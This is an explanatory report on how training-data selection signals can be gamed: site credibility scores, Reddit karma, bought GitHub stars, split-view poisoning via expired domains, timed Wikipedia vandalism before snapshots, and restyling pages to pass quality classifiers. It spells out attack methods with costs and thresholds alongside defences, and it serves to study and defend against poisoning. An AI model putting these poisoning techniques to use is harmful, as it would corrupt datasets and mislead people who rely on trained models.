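| Text and links over three months | 0.107 | 0.515 |

Text and links each helped, and combining them worked better than using either alone. But an average error of 0.107 is large near the middle of the scale. Lin and colleagues' merged scores are 0.47 for the Daily Caller, 0.53 for Fox News and 0.59 for MSNBC, so an error of that size could move any of the three across Williams and colleagues' threshold. The largest errors matter more to an attacker, who needs only one site with a badly inflated score. Links did poorly when judged by their largest errors, and Kondrup and colleagues suspect that sites with few links are the reason.

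Link-based predictions also go out of date quickly. Only 19% of the links in the three monthly graphs appeared in all three. In a second task, labeling sites as reliable or unreliable, a links-only network trained on October's graph got 73% right in October but 47.5% in November. A network that also used text dropped only from 81.4% to 81.2%.

This second task used a much larger set of 662,575 labels, most of them from lists of legitimate sites and phishing sites, which imitate real sites to steal passwords. The best model reached 85%. A model trained only on the misinformation labels got 47% on the full test set, worse than giving every site the same label. The 85% mostly measures how well the model recognises phishing sites, which are unreliable in a different way from sites that publish false news.

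### Asking a language model

A language model can rate a site when given only its name, without any training on ratings. Kondrup and colleagues tried this with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. They summarise its errors as about 15% on average and above 70% at worst. The exact figures are the 0.162 and 0.765 in the table, or 0.158 and 0.719 with web search. These are distances on the rating scale, not the share of sites the model got wrong. The average error is hardly better than the 0.167 that comes from predicting the same score for every site.

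The model also refused to rate 330 of 1,722 sites (19%), almost always because it lacked information about them. Web search reduced the refusals to 98. On the larger set of labels, it refused about 40% without search.

ChatGPT did better in a test by Williams and colleagues, correctly classifying 78% of the sites for which they had its ratings, compared with 82% for their own graph network. Their test covered only news sites, whereas GPT-5-mini scored about 53% in CrediBench's second task on a list full of phishing addresses. Language models seem to do better on publications that people have written about.

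A model may rate an obscure website by its name. In *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?*, Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi (2026) asked two models about new sites that Media Bias/Fact Check had rated low. Meta's Llama 3.3 gave migrationcenter.co.uk a medium rating because the name suggested a specialist in British immigration. Google's Gemma 3 rated quantisophy.com high after inventing an owner with a doctorate in physics and a career in finance. It also falsely described gooddaytemple.com as a Californian charity with a published address and good reviews. These few examples give no error rate, but they suggest that an owner can sometimes get a better rating just by choosing a respectable-sounding name.

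Using several models to rate a site may not help much. Eldifrawi and colleagues cite an audit by Yang and Menczer in which nine language models' ratings correlated at 0.79 with one another but only at about 0.50 with the experts' ratings, so the models probably share some mistakes. *Decoding AI Judgment* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025) compared three models with NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check and found patterns in the linguistic features that the models associate with credibility. A site owner who knew those patterns could write to fit them.

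### Judging a new site by its articles

Graph networks have little data on a new site because few other sites link to it. Eldifrawi and colleagues instead rated sites by the content of their articles. They collected 25,141 articles from 300 sites and gave them to Llama 3.3 without naming the site. The model judged whether each article matched evidence from a Google search, was politically biased, used propaganda techniques and had an honest headline. A decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no tests, then used these judgements to rate the site's credibility as low, medium or high.

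Newer articles counted for more:

weight = 1 ÷ (year of the newest article − year of this article + 1)

With these weights, the method matched Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings for 88% of sites, compared with 83% without them. A separate test covered 60 sites with articles published after Llama's release, and half of the sites hadn't existed before the release. The method matched the ratings for 92% of these sites, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5, using only what it had learned in training, matched 56%. This is promising for new sites, but it is a single test on a small sample and measures agreement with one rater.

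The weights can give a single article great influence. The researchers had five articles from act.tv, one from 2025 with a weight of 1 and four from 2016 with a weight of 0.1 each, so the new article made up 71% of the total weight. Llama misclassified it as factual, and the site's rating rose from medium to high. No such errors occurred for sites with eight or more articles, and Eldifrawi and colleagues recommend using more than eight recent ones.

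That advice protects against accidents better than against a determined owner. Suppose a site has eight poor articles from 2020 and publishes eight careful ones in 2026. Each old article has one seventh the weight of a new one, so the new ones make up 87.5% of the total weight. The same weighting would also catch a good site soon after it went bad, so a developer who weakened it would catch such sites later.

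### Finding unreliable sites through links and search terms

Lists of unreliable sites don't stay useful for long. *Detection and Discovery of Misinformation Sources using Attributed Webgraphs* (Carragher, Williams and Carley, 2024) found that over half the domains on unmaintained blocklists from 2017 to 2019 were dead. Some owners had moved their sites to new domains. In 2019, the founders of YourNewsWire, a site that fact-checkers had repeatedly criticised, changed its address to newspunch.com after complaining that Facebook's fact-checking had cost them revenue.

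Carragher and colleagues therefore looked for unreliable sites through backlinks, the links that a site receives. They first found 270 sites that each linked to at least three known unreliable sites, with at least 400,000 such links in total. They then collected the 100 domains that each of these sites linked to most, which gave about 11,600 candidates, and used classifiers to pick out roughly 2,000 as unreliable, politically extreme news sites. They checked 200 of these by hand and found that 47% frequently published misinformation. Many of the mistakes came from the filter for news, since 42% of the 200 weren't news sites. Of those that were, 83% were unreliable.

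Carragher and colleagues also trained classifiers on 3,211 rated sites. Their best graph network was right about 84% of the time. That was barely ahead of a simpler model that used only each site's own link statistics, though the graph network was better at identifying unreliable sites. Outgoing links were more useful than incoming ones. The researchers suggest that this is because site owners choose their outgoing links, so those links better reflect the owners' intentions.

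Williams and colleagues added search terms they call "dredge words", which are phrases, such as "flu shot injury", that bring up an unreliable site among the top search results. They collected 3,939 of these phrases for 46 sites, then used the ones that also appeared on Twitter to search for more unreliable sites. Of the finds they were most confident about, 7 of the top 10 and 11 of the top 20 were correct. A graph network without the phrases did better, with 18 of its top 20 correct. When they added the phrases to the network, its top 10 predictions were seven social media sites and three domains belonging to Amazon and iTunes, because those sites also came up in the searches.

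The network without the phrases did find a small link farm. Six of its 25 most confident predictions were sites that sold dubious medical products, shared a page template and a server address, and often linked to one another. These six also linked more than any other sites to another site on the expert-rated list, one with instructions on how to "detox" from vaccines.

### What a site owner can change

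Kondrup, Carragher, Williams and Eldifrawi, each with colleagues, tested their models on sites as they found them. None of the four papers tests what happens when an owner alters a site to raise its score, so the costs below are inferred from how the scores work.

| Input | Who controls it | Cost of changing it |
|---|---|---|
| Name | The owner | A registration fee, plus the loss of existing links if an established site moves |
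| Text | The owner | Low for a few good articles, higher for a steady supply |
| Outgoing links | The owner | Almost nothing |
| Incoming links | Owners of other sites, who may be the same person | From nothing for a link on a free blog to a high price for one on a respected site |
| Rater lists | The rating organisations | High for a better rating, low for escaping a bad one under a new name |

Outgoing links are the easiest to fake. Suppose a simplified graph network updates a site's score by averaging it with the scores of the sites it shares links with. A site that starts at 0.2 and shares links with three sites at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 stays at 0.2 after one update. If the owner then adds links to four respected sites at 0.9, the average becomes 4.4 ÷ 8, or 0.55. A trained network could learn to give such links little weight, but only if its training data included sites that had added links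 this way. In explaining why outgoing links work so well, Carragher and colleagues assume that owners have no reason to disguise their intentions, but a widely used credibility score would give them one.

Incoming links may be easier to arrange than they look. Carragher and colleagues' network used only the ten domains that linked to each site most often, so one link from a respected newspaper might not be counted, and a few sites under the same ownership could fill the list by linking repeatedly. The medical sellers' sites were already the top six for the vaccine site. Those links probably hurt the sellers by tying them to a site with a bad rating, but a group of unrated sites wouldn't have had that problem.

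A graph network also makes it possible to lower another site's score. Under PageRank, an extra incoming link never lowers a site's score, but a graph network can learn to treat links from certain places as a bad sign. In Carragher and colleagues' data, sites with a larger share of incoming links from Blogspot tended to be less reliable (correlation −0.25). Blogspot blogs are free, so a competitor could in principle create many that link to an honest site. Small sites would be affected most, because fewer links are enough to change the proportions.

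Kondrup and colleagues have published their code and labels, along with a service that returns a domain's score. Researchers need these to check the work, but a website's owner can also use them to see whether a change to the site has raised its score.

### Whether developers should use the scores

Published training pipelines make little use of domain reputation apart from blocklists, and researchers have generally developed credibility scores for other purposes. Lin and colleagues suggest using them to label social media posts and choose which articles to fact-check, and Williams and colleagues discuss ranking unreliable sites lower in search. Kondrup and colleagues mention systems that retrieve web pages for a language model as a possible use, but do not report testing the scores in such a system.

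The best argument for using these scores in training or retrieval is that a page's text can't show everything that matters about its publisher. A false article can be well written, and a quality classifier may score it highly. Williams and colleagues point out that a site can report accurately but with a heavy slant, and that readers may judge it differently once they know it has close ties to a hostile government. Expert raters can take these things into account, and their broad agreement suggests that they are measuring something real.

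A site's score is a crude guide to any one page. Lin and colleagues note that low-quality sites often republish articles from good ones, such as the Associated Press, so a developer who blocked the whole site would lose those articles too. New and small sites are also at a disadvantage. Carragher and colleagues excluded every site with fewer than 10,000 incoming links, which removed most of the inactive sites but also more than 500 active ones.

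The dispute over political bias is harder to settle. Existing lists of unreliable sites contain more from the extreme right than from the extreme left, and searches that start from those lists reproduce the imbalance. Among the newly discovered news sites whose politics Carragher and colleagues classified, 67 were on the extreme right and 7 on the extreme left. They say that nobody knows the true proportions, so the imbalance could reflect the raters, the sites or both. Lin and colleagues take the agreement between raters as evidence that the differences are real, but raters with similar political views would also agree, and merging their ratings wouldn't remove a shared bias. Language models aren't a neutral alternative, since Yang and Menczer found that the models rated left-leaning sites higher. Carragher and colleagues also warn that government censors could use their methods against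 opposition sites.

These objections are strongest for sites in the middle of the scale, where raters disagree and prediction errors are large compared with the gaps between sites. Williams and colleagues divided sites into reliable and unreliable partly because they saw no clear reason for one site to score 0.571 and another 0.570. A developer would have better grounds for excluding the few sites that every rater puts near zero than for using the full scale to decide how much of each site to include. Even that list would need regular checking, because the sites' owners can move to new addresses, and someone else can buy an expired domain that still has a good rating.

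## Fake votes, expired domains and timed Wikipedia edits

Someone who buys an expired domain also gets the reputation its previous owner built. People can exploit existing trust in a similar way by adding fake votes to a post, or by editing Wikipedia shortly before a developer's copy of it is made.

### Reddit karma and GPT-2

OpenAI used Reddit votes to choose pages for WebText, the training set for its 2019 language model GPT-2. Radford, Wu and colleagues explain in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* that checking a whole web crawl by hand would have been too expensive, so they collected pages linked from Reddit, a site where users post links and vote on them. A link counted only if its post had at least 3 karma, which is roughly upvotes minus downvotes. The researchers took this as a sign that other users had found the page interesting, educational or "just funny".

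Reddit counts the author's own vote, so a new post starts at 1 karma, and anyone with two spare accounts could raise it to the three that WebText required. Before 2019, few people had any reason to do this to influence a training set, because OpenAI hadn't published the rule. But marketers who were already promoting links on Reddit could have got their pages into WebText without knowing that it existed.

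Other groups then copied the rule. OpenWebText (2019) was an attempt to rebuild OpenAI's unpublished collection, and OpenWebText2, part of a larger open training set called the Pile (2020), extended that work to newer links. By then the rule was public, and anyone could act on it.

Karma now has much less influence on training data, apart from the lists of socially shared links mentioned earlier. Votes also still influence some of the examples that developers use to train quality classifiers. OpenAI used WebText as a source of good examples for GPT-3's filter, and the ELI5 answers used to train *Olmo 3*'s classifier come from a Reddit forum where users vote on them. A fake vote could at most help add one text to many thousands of other examples.

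### How much one vote can do

Votes on Reddit attract more votes. For *Random Voting Effects in Social-Digital Spaces* (2015), researchers gave random Reddit posts a single upvote or downvote and compared their final scores. An upvote raised the average score and raised scores among the most successful posts. A downvote lowered the average but didn't make a post less likely to reach a very high score. The researchers estimated that only about 0.25% of Reddit's daily visitors voted on what they saw, which helps explain why a single vote could matter so much.

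*Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (2016) distinguishes this sort of nudging from brigading, in which a large group agrees to vote the same way. According to the paper, platforms could easily detect most brigades, but nudging was the easiest and most common form of manipulation. It worked because Reddit's default ranking gave more visibility to posts that got votes early. A user could get a similar benefit by downvoting competing posts.

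Reddit tried to make manipulation harder with "vote fuzzing", which it used until June 2014. *Popularity and Quality in Social News Aggregators* (2015) describes this as changing the displayed upvotes and downvotes by the same amount. Fuzzing made it harder to see how people had voted, but the score stayed accurate, so it would not have stopped a post from reaching a threshold such as WebText's.

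These studies describe Reddit as it was about a decade ago, and its ranking and defences may work differently today. They still show that any low threshold is vulnerable, because a platform may notice hundreds of coordinated votes but miss the two needed to reach a developer's threshold of 3 karma.

### Six million suspected fake stars

GitHub stars are a similar kind of vote. Three in four developers surveyed for *What's in a GitHub Star?* (2018) said they considered the number of stars before using or contributing to a project. Researchers use stars too. The tool described in *Sampling Projects in GitHub for MSR Studies* (2021) collects only repositories with at least 10 stars, which excludes over 95% of those written in Java. Its developers chose this threshold to keep the collection manageable and accept that stars are a poor guide to quality.

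Stars are also for sale. He, Kapravelos and colleagues (2024), in *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub*, searched public records of GitHub activity from July 2019 to December 2024, which contain 326 million stars. Their detector, StarScout, looks for two patterns. The first is an account that stars one repository, does at most one other thing there on the same day, and never appears again. The second is a group of accounts that keep starring the same repositories at about the same time. StarScout flags a group when it finds:

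- at least 50 accounts and at least 10 repositories, and
- for every one of those repositories, a period of 30 days in which at least 25 of the accounts starred it.

The second pattern is hard for sellers to avoid, because they promise delivery within days or weeks and need to reuse their accounts. Accounts that fit this pattern gave 4.93 million of the suspected fake stars, and the throwaway accounts gave 1.06 million. Together, these stars make up a little under 2% of all the stars in the data.

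A repository can receive fake stars without buying any, since fake accounts also star popular projects to look normal. He and colleagues therefore narrowed their list from 26,254 repositories to 18,617 that had probably run a fake-star campaign. To stay on the list, a repository needed at least one month in which it received more than 50 suspected stars and they made up more than half of that month's total. Suspected stars also had to exceed 10% of all its stars. Campaigns became much more common in 2024. In July of that year, 16.7% of the repositories that gained 50 or more stars were on the list.

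Nobody outside GitHub can check directly whether a star is fake, so He and colleagues looked for indirect evidence. By January 2025, 90% of the listed repositories had disappeared from GitHub, compared with 5% of a random sample of repositories with at least 50 stars. StarScout also found 81% of the repositories in a malware campaign that others had already documented. This is good evidence that the list consists mostly of bad repositories, but weaker evidence about individual stars, because GitHub may have deleted many of the repositories for spreading malware and not for buying stars. The researchers therefore call their findings "suspected", and note that even a detector with 99% precision would wrongly accuse about 180 repositories.

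Most of these campaigns probably had little effect on training data. About 84% of the repositories were active for less than ten days, so a dataset builder would have had to copy them in that time. Judging by their names, the deleted ones seem to have been malware posing as pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency bots. The surviving repositories are more relevant. In a selection that the researchers sorted by subject, AI was the largest category after spam and phishing, at 16.6%, and included academic projects and start-up products.

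### Prices and discounts

A star threshold is cheap to pass. He and colleagues list sellers who charged between $0.10 and $1.62 per star in July 2024. The smallest order on the list, 20 stars for $2.40, would have been enough for a threshold of 5 or 10, and 100 stars would have cost as little as $10. StarScout wouldn't help much with the lowest thresholds, because it excludes any repository with fewer than 50 suspected stars.

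Fake stars seem to attract fewer real ones than the Reddit experiment might suggest. A 1% increase in a repository's fake stars was associated with a 0.07% increase in real stars the next month and 0.03% the month after, followed by a small decrease. A 1% increase in real stars was associated with a 0.36% increase in real stars the next month. These are correlations, and the owners who buy stars may also be the ones who neglect their projects. But they suggest that buying stars adds few beyond those bought, which is still enough for someone trying to pass a fixed threshold.

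The defence against fake votes is to stop counting every vote equally. He et al. propose giving more weight to stars from active users, or from developers who actually use the software, and ignoring stars from suspicious accounts. One malware repository in their data had 111 stars, of which they suspected at least 109 were fake. Ignoring those 109 would leave two stars, too few to pass even a threshold of 5.

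Ignoring suspicious votes is safer than punishing the repositories that received them. If an AI developer excluded every project with fake stars, a competitor could get an honest project excluded by buying fake stars for it. Fake accounts also star popular repositories to look genuine, so those repositories would be excluded too.

Discounting fake stars requires recognising the accounts that gave them, and some are hard to recognise. About 15% of the accounts in the suspected campaigns also created repositories and uploaded code, and the researchers couldn't always tell whether the people behind them were real. Earlier work they cite found that sellers of Facebook likes had escaped similar detectors by imitating ordinary users. GitHub has private information that would help, such as IP addresses. It removes fake stars, but unevenly. One phishing repository lost nearly all of its fake stars,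 while another kept 175 of 197 for at least a year. The security company Socket has built the detector into its product, which warns customers when their software depends on a project with a history of fake stars.

### Do stars help a model?

There may be a simpler solution for training data. *SantaCoder* (Ben Allal, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested whether code from popular repositories makes a better training set, as earlier projects, including the Pile, had assumed. The researchers trained models with 1.1 billion parameters on Python, Java and JavaScript, once with a standard dataset and once with only files from repositories with at least 5 stars.

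| Language | Code before the star filter | Code after | Missing lines restored without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 75.6 GB | 26.6 GB | 42% | 37% |
| Java | 110 GB | 35.8 GB | 64% | 54% |
| JavaScript | 82.7 GB | 20.8 GB | 61% | 57% |

The last two columns show how often each model exactly restored a line that the researchers had removed from a program. The filtered model also did worse at writing programs from a description. Given 100 attempts at each problem, it solved 3 to 6% fewer on two standard tests.

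The filter removed more than two thirds of the code, so the smaller amount of data might explain the result. Ben Allal and colleagues doubt that this fully explains it, because the model trained on the filtered code fell behind early in training. Over 40% of the files in their dataset came from repositories without stars, and many of these files were evidently useful. Other filters did better. For example, removing more near-duplicates improved scores for writing programs by 1 to 4%.

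This result came from one small model from 2022, and a different threshold or a larger model might give another. Still, a developer who filters by stars lets people get their code into the training set by buying stars, and may also get a worse model. Reflection avoids both problems by using stars only to choose between identical copies of a file.

### Buying the addresses in a dataset

One phishing repository in He and colleagues' study looked like an ordinary machine-learning project for six months before its owner added a link to malware, so anyone who checked it at the start would have found nothing wrong. Some training sets have the same weakness on a much larger scale because they contain web addresses rather than the content found there.

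Image datasets are commonly published as lists of web addresses and captions, and users download the images themselves. A list may contain hundreds of millions of entries. Publishers do this because of storage costs, copyright and privacy. But a domain's owner only rents it, and when the owner stops paying, somebody else can register the name and put any image at the old address. The list hasn't changed, so everyone who downloads the dataset afterwards gets the new owner's image with the original caption.

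Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, call this split-view poisoning, because the publisher and a later user see different content at the same address. They checked the domains in ten datasets and later added three newer datasets. The table shows the share of each dataset hosted on expired domains, and the minimum share a buyer could control for $1,000.

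| Dataset | Entries (millions) | Released | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMC4-FF | 375 | 2023 | 0.14% | 0.01% |
| Falcon RefinedWeb | 276 | 2023 | 0.24% | 0.02% |
| OBELISC | 353 | 2023 | 0.09% | 0.01% |
| LAION-2B-en | 2,323 | 2022 | 0.29% | 0.01% |
| LAION-2B-multi | 2,266 | 2022 | 0.55% | 0.02% |
| LAION-1B-nolang | 1,272 | 2022 | 0.37% | 0.02% |
| COYO-700M | 747 | 2022 | 1.51% | 0.10% |
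| LAION-400M | 408 | 2021 | 0.71% | 0.05% |
| Conceptual 12M | 12 | 2021 | 1.19% | 0.12% |
| CC-3M | 3.3 | 2018 | 1.04% | 0.08% |
| VGG Face | 2.6 | 2015 | 3.70% | 0.17% |
| FaceScrub | 0.10 | 2014 | 4.51% | 0.61% |
| PubFig | 0.06 | 2010 | 6.48% | 0.32% |

The paper's text gives a slightly different range for the original ten, 0.02 to 0.79%. Older datasets are easier to poison because more of their domains have expired, but new ones are vulnerable too. The researchers checked COYO-700M on the day of its release and found that $1,000 would already buy enough expired domains to control 0.1% of its images, or about 750,000. Its publishers had taken nearly a year to collect the addresses, and some domains had expired in that time. At 2023 prices, control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, about 41,000 images, cost no more than $60 a year.

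Someone who buys an expired domain can only affect people who download the dataset afterward, so Carlini and colleagues measured how many people were still downloading. They bought six expired domains from each of the original ten datasets and recorded the requests, without serving any images. To exclude search engines and other crawlers, they counted a visitor as downloading a dataset only if it requested at least 90% of that dataset's addresses on their domains and made few other requests. For CC-3M, this filter cut the monthly count from 2,401 visitors to 64. Even with these strict rules, they counted over 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

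They also tested how much harm such a purchase could do. In their own copy of LAION-400M, they replaced images that a buyer could have controlled for under $1,000 in total, then trained a model that matches images with captions. Replacing 1,000 images for each target, or 0.00025% of the dataset, made the model mislabel 60% of the images they targeted. In a second test, they made the safety filter of the image generator Stable Diffusion mistake harmless pictures for sexual content about 90% of the time. Both tests used image models, so the percentages can't be applied to chatbots trained on text.

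Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that someone had already used the method. In CC-3M, they found one domain that had changed hands and now returned different images, but its new owner was only showing adverts. They found no malicious case in LAION-400M either, though they could examine only a sample of its domains.

### Checking content against a fingerprint

A dataset's publisher can prevent split-view poisoning by storing a cryptographic hash with each image's web address. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and any change to the file produces a different hash. Users compute the hash of each image they download and discard the image if its hash doesn't match the stored one.

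By the May 2024 version of the paper, six of the ten original datasets had published such hashes: CC-3M, Conceptual 12M and the four from LAION. The three datasets from 2023 came out after the paper's first version but still had none. The researchers also added an optional check to img2dataset, a download tool that made about three quarters of the requests to their domains. Published hashes don't help if users ignore them. FaceScrub and PubFig already had hashes, but the researchers found that only one of the six most popular download programs for each dataset made any use of them.

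Developers have a reason to leave the check off, since strict checking would discard many harmless images to exclude a small number of malicious ones. Of CC-3M's 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Most of the others had probably changed for innocent reasons, such as a website resizing its pictures. Perceptual hashes, which stay similar when an image changes slightly, would keep more of them, but an attacker can design an image to pass this check too.

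One reviewer objected that the attack works only where developers have left out standard protection. Carlini and colleagues replied that the developers of every large dataset in the previous decade had left it out. Both points seem fair. The attack doesn't reveal a new flaw in computer security, but the protection has a real drawback, so many developers may keep leaving it out.

### When a domain changes hands

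Developers who train on text from Common Crawl are less exposed, because the archive stores the text itself. Buying a domain today can't change what the crawler collected last year. But the next crawl can include the new owner's pages, and old links to the site and any credibility rating that raters haven't updated will still count in its favour.

The running domain score described earlier, which combines a site's old score with the average of its latest pages, shows how long this advantage might last. If a site starts with a score of 0.9, the new owner's pages all score 0.1, and each new batch counts for a tenth of the result, the site's score drops below 0.5 only after the seventh batch. A crawler that reset the score to a neutral 0.5 when the domain changed hands would remove most of the advantage immediately.

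The crawler would have to detect a change of owner, and registration records are imperfect evidence of one. In their search of CC-3M, Carlini and colleagues found two domains that had altered images and seemed to have new owners. The owners turned out to be the same, and their registrations had lapsed for a while. Automatic resets would have penalised both sites for a missed payment. They would also penalise a newspaper that had been sold to a responsible publisher. They could miss a buyer who acquired the company that owned a domain and left the registration unchanged. A sensible compromise would be to sample the site's pages again when the records change, and to reset the score only if the content had changed as well.

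Changed content alone would be a poor sign of tampering. Within about five months of LAION-400M's release, 175 million of its images had changed measurably, and nearly three quarters of its domains had at least one changed image.

### Editing Wikipedia before a snapshot

Anyone can insert a false statement into Wikipedia, but editors often remove vandalism within minutes, so an edit made at a random time would seldom end up in a developer's copy. An attacker can time the edit, however, because Wikipedia forbids crawling the live site and instead publishes complete snapshots, which for the English edition begin on the 1st and 20th of each month. If the attacker edits an article just before the snapshot reaches it, the edit stays in that snapshot permanently, even if an editor reverts it minutes later. Carlini and colleagues call this frontrunning.

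An attacker has to know when the snapshot will reach a particular article. A snapshot of English Wikipedia takes nearly a day to make, but it copies articles in a fixed order at a fairly steady speed, and Wikipedia publishes its start time. The researchers could use the previous snapshot to predict when an article would be copied, usually to within about 30 minutes. In 18 months of edits, they found that roughly 32% of reversions came more than an hour after the edit.

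To estimate how many articles an attacker could affect, they had to allow for two ways of failing. An edit may come too late for the snapshot, or so early that somebody reverts it first. For a given choice of timing, the share of edits that a snapshot preserves is

share = average over all articles of (chance that nobody has reverted the edit yet) × (1 if the edit came before the snapshot, 0 if it came after)

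As a hypothetical example, if a quarter of the edits were made early enough and a quarter of those survived until the snapshot, one sixteenth of the edits, or about 6%, would be in the snapshot. Editing earlier increases the first fraction but reduces the second. The researchers tried different timings, and the best one got 6.5% of the edits into the snapshot.

They estimated this from past records because they considered it unethical to vandalise Wikipedia as a test. Where they weren't sure exactly when a snapshot had copied an article, they made the assumption least favourable to the attacker. But they chose the best timing with hindsight and left out Wikipedia's limits on rapid editing. To alter 6.5% of the encyclopedia, an attacker would have to edit all of it, and administrators would block the account long before that. The figure makes more sense as the average chance that one edit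 to one article would succeed. Someone who cared about a single article could try again at later snapshots, although repeated vandalism would attract attention.

Many smaller editions are easier targets. Of the 35 other languages Carlini and colleagues examined, 22 had a higher share than English. The median was 8.2% and the highest was 25.3%. Smaller editions take less time to copy, which makes the timing more predictable. They also tend to make up a larger part of the training data in their languages, so a false statement there may have more influence on a model.

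### Random order and a day's delay

Wikipedia could make it harder to predict when each article will be copied by copying articles in random order. The researchers put the average time before a reversion at 2.5 hours. If a snapshot took 24 hours, a malicious edit would typically stay up for about a tenth of that time, so roughly 90% of such edits would miss the snapshot. An attacker with several accounts could improve the odds of being included by repeatedly restoring the edit.

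A delay before publication would protect the snapshot better. Wikipedia could copy each article, wait a day, and then apply any corrections that trusted editors had made. Accepting changes from anyone else during the wait would let an attacker delete good text. The researchers estimate that waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of bad edits that editors catch from 50% to 90%.

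Wikimedia's researchers acknowledged the weakness before the paper came out. Carlini and colleagues report which datasets adopted hashes, but they don't report that Wikipedia adopted either proposal. A developer could act without waiting for Wikipedia by comparing two consecutive snapshots and using only the sentences that appear in both, though the paper doesn't test this. Doing so would remove most edits that editors reverted between the two snapshots, but it would also leave out the newest material.

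All these measures depend on an editor noticing the problem. A false statement in a rarely read article may stay for months, and so may a citation to a propaganda site that looks like an ordinary news source. Graf and colleagues have since extended this research to comments on other people's pages. These comments can enter a crawl without precise timing if the site's owner leaves them up.

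## Rewriting text to pass a quality classifier

Published training pipelines score pages mostly on their text, which the page's owner controls. An owner can therefore try to raise a page's quality-classifier score alone, while buying links or stars requires other people. The owner can explain the subject better, or keep the content and copy the style of pages that score well.

### How developers build a classifier

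Many developers train a quality classifier on two collections of text, one that they consider good and one from the ordinary web. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, describe the steps:

1. The developer runs every text through a program that turns it into an embedding. Nait Saada and colleagues used embeddings of 384 numbers.
2. The developer trains a simple statistical model to tell the good texts from an equal number of ordinary ones.
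3. The model gives every page in the crawl a score from 0 to 1, which estimates the probability that the page came from the good collection.
4. The developer keeps the highest-scoring share of pages, such as the top 10%, or every page above a threshold.

Developers have used different collections of text as examples of good writing. The survey *Examining User-Friendly and Open-Sourced Large GPT Models* (2023) describes an early classifier that learned from WebText, Wikipedia and books. Meta used Wikipedia for its first LLaMA model.

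A large language model can supply the labels instead. Having it rate the whole web would cost too much, so developers have it rate a sample of pages and train a smaller model to reproduce the ratings. For FineWeb-Edu, Meta's Llama 3 rated pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. The smaller model has 110 million parameters, against Llama 3's 70 billion, and can read at most 512 tokens (a few hundred words) at a time. Developers usually keep pages that score at least 3.

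The instructions for Llama 3 award points for relevance to school subjects, coherence and clear writing. None of the five criteria mentions accuracy.

The table compares the classifiers used to build three well-known open datasets: DCLM and FineWeb-Edu, both mentioned earlier, and Nemotron-CC, Nvidia's filtered version of Common Crawl.

| Dataset | What the classifier learned from | Type of model |
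|---|---|---|
| DCLM | Answers from ELI5, and OpenHermes, a set of largely AI-written instructions and responses | fastText |
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama 3's ratings of web pages | 110 million parameters |
| Nemotron-CC (two versions) | Similar ratings by the language models Mixtral and Nemotron-4 | 110 million parameters |

fastText is a very fast program for sorting text into categories. The developers of *MiniCPM4* (2025), a family of small models that run on phones and laptops, chose it because classifiers based on language models generally perform well but cost much more to run. Its results depend heavily on the examples. For *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025), which describes an Arabic model, developers trained three fastText classifiers on different collections. On one set of web pages, one of these performed poorly and another did moderately well.

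### A toy fastText score

fastText learns a list of numbers for each word, averages the lists for all the words in a document, and calculates a score from the average. When there are only two categories, this amounts to giving each word a single value, positive if the word is typical of the good texts and negative if it is typical of the ordinary ones:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a))

Here, a is the average value of the words. An average of 0 gives a score of 0.5. The values below are invented to show how the same fact can get two different scores.

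| Style | Words and their values | Average | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatty | so −1, yeah −7, water 1, boils 1, way −3, cooler −1, up 0, a 0, mountain 1 | −1 | 0.27 |
| Encyclopedic | water 1, boils 1, at 0, a 0, lower 1, temperature 3, at 0, high 0, altitude 3 | 1 | 0.73 |

With a threshold of 0.5, a developer would keep the encyclopedic sentence and drop the chatty one. Changing "lower" to "higher" in the encyclopedic sentence would make it false, but it would still score 0.73 if the two words had the same value. Real fastText models can also use short phrases, but they can't check whether a claim is true.

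Because the score depends on an average, good text can also hide bad text. If a page has 900 words with an average value of 1 and 100 words with an average of −1, the overall average is 0.8 and the page scores 0.69. The 100 words would score 0.27 by themselves.

The larger classifiers read words in context, so a list of word values can't describe them. They still respond strongly to style.

### Rewriting 100,000 pages in the style of Wikipedia

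In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) took 100,000 random pages from FineWeb, the larger collection from which FineWeb-Edu was filtered. They had a language model, Qwen 2.5, rewrite each page to look like a Wikipedia article of about the same length, without adding or removing information. They then scored both versions with three classifiers.

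| Classifier | Average score, original | Average score, rewritten | Low-scoring pages that reached 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 6% |
| Nemotron-CC, Mixtral version | 1.17 | 1.60 | over 7% |
| Nemotron-CC, Nemotron-4 version | 1.18 | 1.59 | 5% |

The last column covers pages that originally scored 2 or less. For FineWeb-Edu, the paper gives 6% in the main text and about 7% in the abstract. FineWeb-Edu's average rose least, but its classifier still accepted about 1% of the rewritten pages at a stricter threshold of 4.

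In one of the paper's examples, a customer's happy account of a cup of tea with chocolate chips in it rose from 0.52 to 2.76 after being rewritten in the third person under a heading. The new score would pass if a developer rounded scores to whole numbers. Rewriting raised the score of a post inviting readers to reply with a haiku from −0.04 to 1.79, but lowered that of a lesson on binary code, which already scored 4.17, by 0.02.

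Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz also sorted pages into 26 topics and compared 20,000 from each. The rewritten versions scored higher on average in every topic. In books and literature, about three quarters of the rewritten versions scored near or above the middle of the original range.

Most rewritten pages still failed, since the average score after rewriting was only about half of what a page needs to pass. But each page got only one general-purpose rewrite, with no attempt to find the wording that scored best. Anyone can download the FineWeb-Edu classifier, so someone promoting a single page could score many versions of it.

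A higher score for a rewritten page isn't always a mistake, because rewriting can remove clutter and make a text easier to learn from. Nemotron-CC's developers rephrased web pages in this style to improve their training data, though only pages that had already passed filtering. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz showed that style changes scores, but they didn't train a model on the newly accepted pages, so it's unclear whether those pages would make a model worse.

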